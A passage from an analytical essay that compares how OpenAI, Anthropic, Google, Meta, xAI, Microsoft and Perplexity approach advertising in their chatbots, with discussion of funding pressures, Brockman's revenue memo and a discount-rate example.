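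Raising money has become harder for OpenAI since the ads began. In August Friar told staff that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility about when to list its shares. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors, who then valued OpenAI at $852 billion, wanted a clearer view of its finances. By December it was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. If investor pressure drives advertising, advertising should have grown during this period, and it did. But OpenAI had said in March that it hoped to bring ads to many more countries during the year, so it may only have been carrying out its plan.

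### Brockman's memo on revenue

On December 3, 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would become the company's main measure as it prepared to go public in 2027. He said projects should generally aim for results within about six months, and staff should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it. He called weekly users a "proxy metric" that needs a second step to turn into revenue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*).

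Time-discounted revenue is the present value of the revenue that a project will bring in:

present value = sum of [revenue in year t / (1 + r)^t]

Here r is the discount rate, or how much less a dollar is worth for each year that OpenAI has to wait for it. The measure isn't necessarily shortsighted. Suppose one project will bring in $100 million in six months, and a second project will bring in $150 million in two years. At a discount rate of 10%, the first is worth about $95 million today and the second about $124 million, so OpenAI should choose the second. The first is worth more only if the rate is above about 31%.

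Brockman's preference for six-month projects suggests a high discount rate, or at least great doubt about revenue that is two years away. He wrote that "two years is an eternity in AI", which is a reasonable view for a company whose products go out of date quickly. But a high rate also favors more ads. In the earlier example, a patient owner with a 10% rate would refuse extra ads that bring in $100 million at once but cost $15 million a year afterward. At 31%, those later losses are worth only about $48 million today, so the extra ads look worthwhile.

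The change of measure matters even apart from the discount rate. When OpenAI counted weekly users, someone on the free plan counted as much as a subscriber, with or without ads. Under the new measure, free users count only if they are likely to subscribe, see ads or bring in money another way. Brockman also wanted OpenAI to use its computing power more efficiently so more of it could earn revenue. Only about 100 million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users pay (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). Advertising is the most obvious way to earn money from the rest.

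Brockman said one reason for the change was OpenAI's coming stock market listing, which would bring more scrutiny of its business metrics. This is clearer evidence of the stock market's influence than anything in Google's code yellow emails, because Brockman was setting priorities for the whole company. Page and Brin had promised before Google's listing to resist such pressure, but Brockman told staff to accept some of it in advance.

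He did set a limit, asking staff to welcome pressures that make the business more disciplined but "resist those which get in the way of the mission". How much this protects ChatGPT's users depends on who decides whether a proposal gets in the way. An engineer can easily show that a new ad format raises revenue, but proving that it harms OpenAI's mission is much harder. OpenAI also describes advertising as part of the mission, because it pays for free access to AI.

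The memo came almost ten months after the first ads, so it cannot be why OpenAI started selling them. The planned listing could have influenced that decision, since Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for one. But OpenAI had other good reasons to want more revenue by then, and nothing public connects the two.

### Why Anthropic has refused so far

On February 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no paid influence on its answers. Anthropic argued that people tell chatbots more about themselves than they tell search engines, and that an assistant that earns money from ads has a reason to look for something to sell. If someone mentions trouble sleeping, a helpful assistant should explore the causes, whether or not there is a product to recommend. Anthropic also worried that companies that start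 with limited advertising tend to expand it as it becomes part of their revenue targets.

The last argument describes much of what happened at Google and Facebook, but the announcement was also marketing, published a few days before the Super Bowl. Altman called Anthropic's commercials dishonest because they showed chatbots inserting sales pitches into their advice, which OpenAI had said it would not allow. The commercials were at best a prediction of where ads might lead.

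Refusing ads costs Anthropic much less than it would cost OpenAI. Anthropic earns its money from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, and in 2025 about 80% of its revenue came from businesses. Its consumer audience is far smaller than ChatGPT's. If Anthropic could show ads to 100 million users and earned $2.50 a year from each, it would make $250 million. That would add about half of one percent to its revenue, which was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $46 billion at an annual rate. At the $55 a year Meta earns per user, ads would bring in $5.5 billion and add 12%, which would be harder to turn down.

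Anthropic made the announcement while it was still losing money. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating profit of $974 million in the second. But investors were willing to cover its losses, and its sales to businesses were growing fast. By the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

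Some of Anthropic's funding comes indirectly from advertising. Its investors Google and Amazon run two of the world's largest advertising businesses and supply much of its computing power. Anthropic owes them and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing in the coming years. If its sales to businesses stopped growing, it would still have to pay that bill, and it would have an audience to which it had never shown ads.

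Nothing binds Anthropic to stay free of ads. Its stated public benefit doesn't mention them, and in February the company promised only to explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider its policy. American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims, so Anthropic could not safely advertise Claude as ad-free while selling ads, but it could announce a new policy and then start. The main deterrent is commercial. Businesses and subscribers who chose Claude partly for its promise of no ads might leave, and a public reversal would embarrass the company.

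Even without ads, Anthropic has some conflicts of interest with its users. It earns more when customers use its models more, so it could gain from answers that are longer than people need, although customers can see the charge on their bills. It has also shown interest in having Claude make purchases and bookings for people. If sellers paid Anthropic a commission on those, it would have some of the same reasons to favor them that a company selling ads has to favor its advertisers.

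### What the other companies do

Microsoft put ads in its Bing chatbot within weeks of launching it in February 2023 and has kept them in its successor, Copilot. It already sold ads on its search engine, so it could add the chatbot to that business.

At the start of 2026, Google had ads in its AI search features but not in its Gemini app, the closest competitor to ChatGPT. It began showing ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, in 2024, and started testing them in AI Mode, a more conversational kind of search, in 2025. Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI lab, said in January 2026 that there were no plans for ads in Gemini. He was surprised that OpenAI had moved to advertising so early and suggested that it might feel it needed more revenue.

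Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used what people say to its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for boots. Meta excludes conversations about subjects such as religion, health and politics, and at first it did not do this in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Elsewhere, people can avoid it only by not talking to Meta AI. The practice raises the price of ads without adding any to the chat, so it would not show up in a count of ads in chatbots.

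xAI became an ad seller when it bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. That August Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in the suggestions of Grok, xAI's chatbot. He said the money would help pay for expensive AI chips.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, began selling sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024, stopped accepting new advertisers the next year, and had abandoned ads by February 2026. Its managers said that ads would make people doubt its answers. The company also had little ad revenue to lose, reportedly only about $20,000 in the last quarter of 2024.

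| Company | Control | Funding need | Revenue besides ads | Main AI rivals | Policy on ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Foundation appoints the directors | Very high | Subscriptions, business customers | Google, Anthropic | In ChatGPT since February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Trust elects most directors; founders have most general votes | High commitments, but large cash reserves | Mostly business customers | OpenAI, Google | None; promised in February 2026 to stay ad-free |
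| Google | Page and Brin | Recently high because of AI investment | Cloud computing, subscriptions | OpenAI | In AI search since 2024; none in the Gemini app as of January 2026 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Recently high because of AI investment | Very little | OpenAI, Google | Chats used to target ads since December 2025 |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | High | Subscriptions, business customers | OpenAI, Google | On X; announced for Grok in August 2025 |
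| Microsoft | Shareholders with equal votes | Low | Software, cloud computing | Google, OpenAI | In its chatbot since 2023 |
| Perplexity | Founders and venture capitalists | High for its size | Subscriptions | Google, OpenAI | Sold from November 2024, dropped by February 2026 |

### How the explanations fit these companies

The profit-seeking baseline predicts most of these decisions. Among the companies without an existing ad business, OpenAI had the most to gain from ads because about 1.1 billion of its weekly users don't pay for a subscription. Anthropic had little to gain and refused. Perplexity tried ads, earned almost nothing and gave up. Microsoft and Meta used ad systems they already had. The main exception is the Gemini app, where Google was passing up a good opportunity to sell ads. The app had around 750 million monthly users in early 2026, and Google had the most experienced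 ad sales staff in the world. A patient company might delay ads to win users from ChatGPT first, much as Meta delayed them on Reels and Threads, but the baseline alone doesn't explain why Google was more patient than OpenAI.

The need for funding explains these choices better. Google could keep Gemini free of ads because its search ads were already making large profits, while OpenAI had no such business. But need alone doesn't explain why Microsoft sold ads or why Perplexity dropped them. It also only partly explains Anthropic, which turned ads down while it was losing money. Anthropic differs from OpenAI less in the size of its losses than in its success in selling to businesses, which gave it a good alternative to ads.

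Shareholders' voting power does not explain well which companies sell ads. Microsoft, the only company in the table whose shareholders have equal votes and no controlling owner, sold ads early. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also sell ads, and ordinary shareholders can't outvote the people in charge there. Needing investors' money doesn't always lead to ads either, since Perplexity needed venture capital and still dropped them. If investors influenced OpenAI's decision, it was because OpenAI needed their money. OpenAI began showing ads a month before its largest funding round, and a new source of revenue may have helped it raise the money, though OpenAI has not said so. Brockman's memo is clearer evidence of investor influence, but it concerns what OpenAI does once it has ads.

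Competition seems to have restrained some companies. Altman postponed ads during OpenAI's code red, when Google's new model threatened ChatGPT. Anthropic used its refusal to attract customers, and Perplexity worried about losing users' trust. Yet OpenAI introduced ads about two months after the code red, when people could still switch to Gemini or Claude and see none, which counts against the idea that rivals keep ads away. OpenAI kept expanding ads to more countries in the fall, after Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue. Rivals may have pushed OpenAI toward more ads by making it spend more on better models and by taking business customers who would have paid for those models. The public evidence does not link any particular expansion of ads to either pressure.

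Founder choice clearly fits some cases. Musk said he wanted ads to pay for chips, and Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that he saw a large opportunity for ads in Meta AI. Anthropic's founders refused ads, and so far their company has kept to that. Altman found ads in AI unsettling but sold them anyway, which counts against the explanation if it means that founders' feelings about advertising decide the matter. He fits well if it means that founders sell ads to pay for something they want more, because he wanted enormous amounts of computing power and a free service for a billion people, and OpenAI could not pay for both from subscriptions. This second version is more plausible, but it would be hard to disprove, since almost any founder who sells ads wants something that costs money.

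The influence of growth teams does not easily explain why OpenAI started selling ads. The company's managers announced the decision as a single program with written principles, when its main measure was still weekly users. Growth teams' influence explains more of what came next. Within seven months OpenAI had added per-click bidding, tools for small businesses, automatic bidding and purchase tracking, each of which makes it easier to increase revenue further. Simo and David Dugan, who runs the ad business, both came from Meta and knew how to build such a system. Anthropic had predicted this kind of expansion in February, but a new ad business would add these features in its first year even if it later stopped growing. Ad load would be better evidence of whether the expansion is continuing, but OpenAI has not published it.
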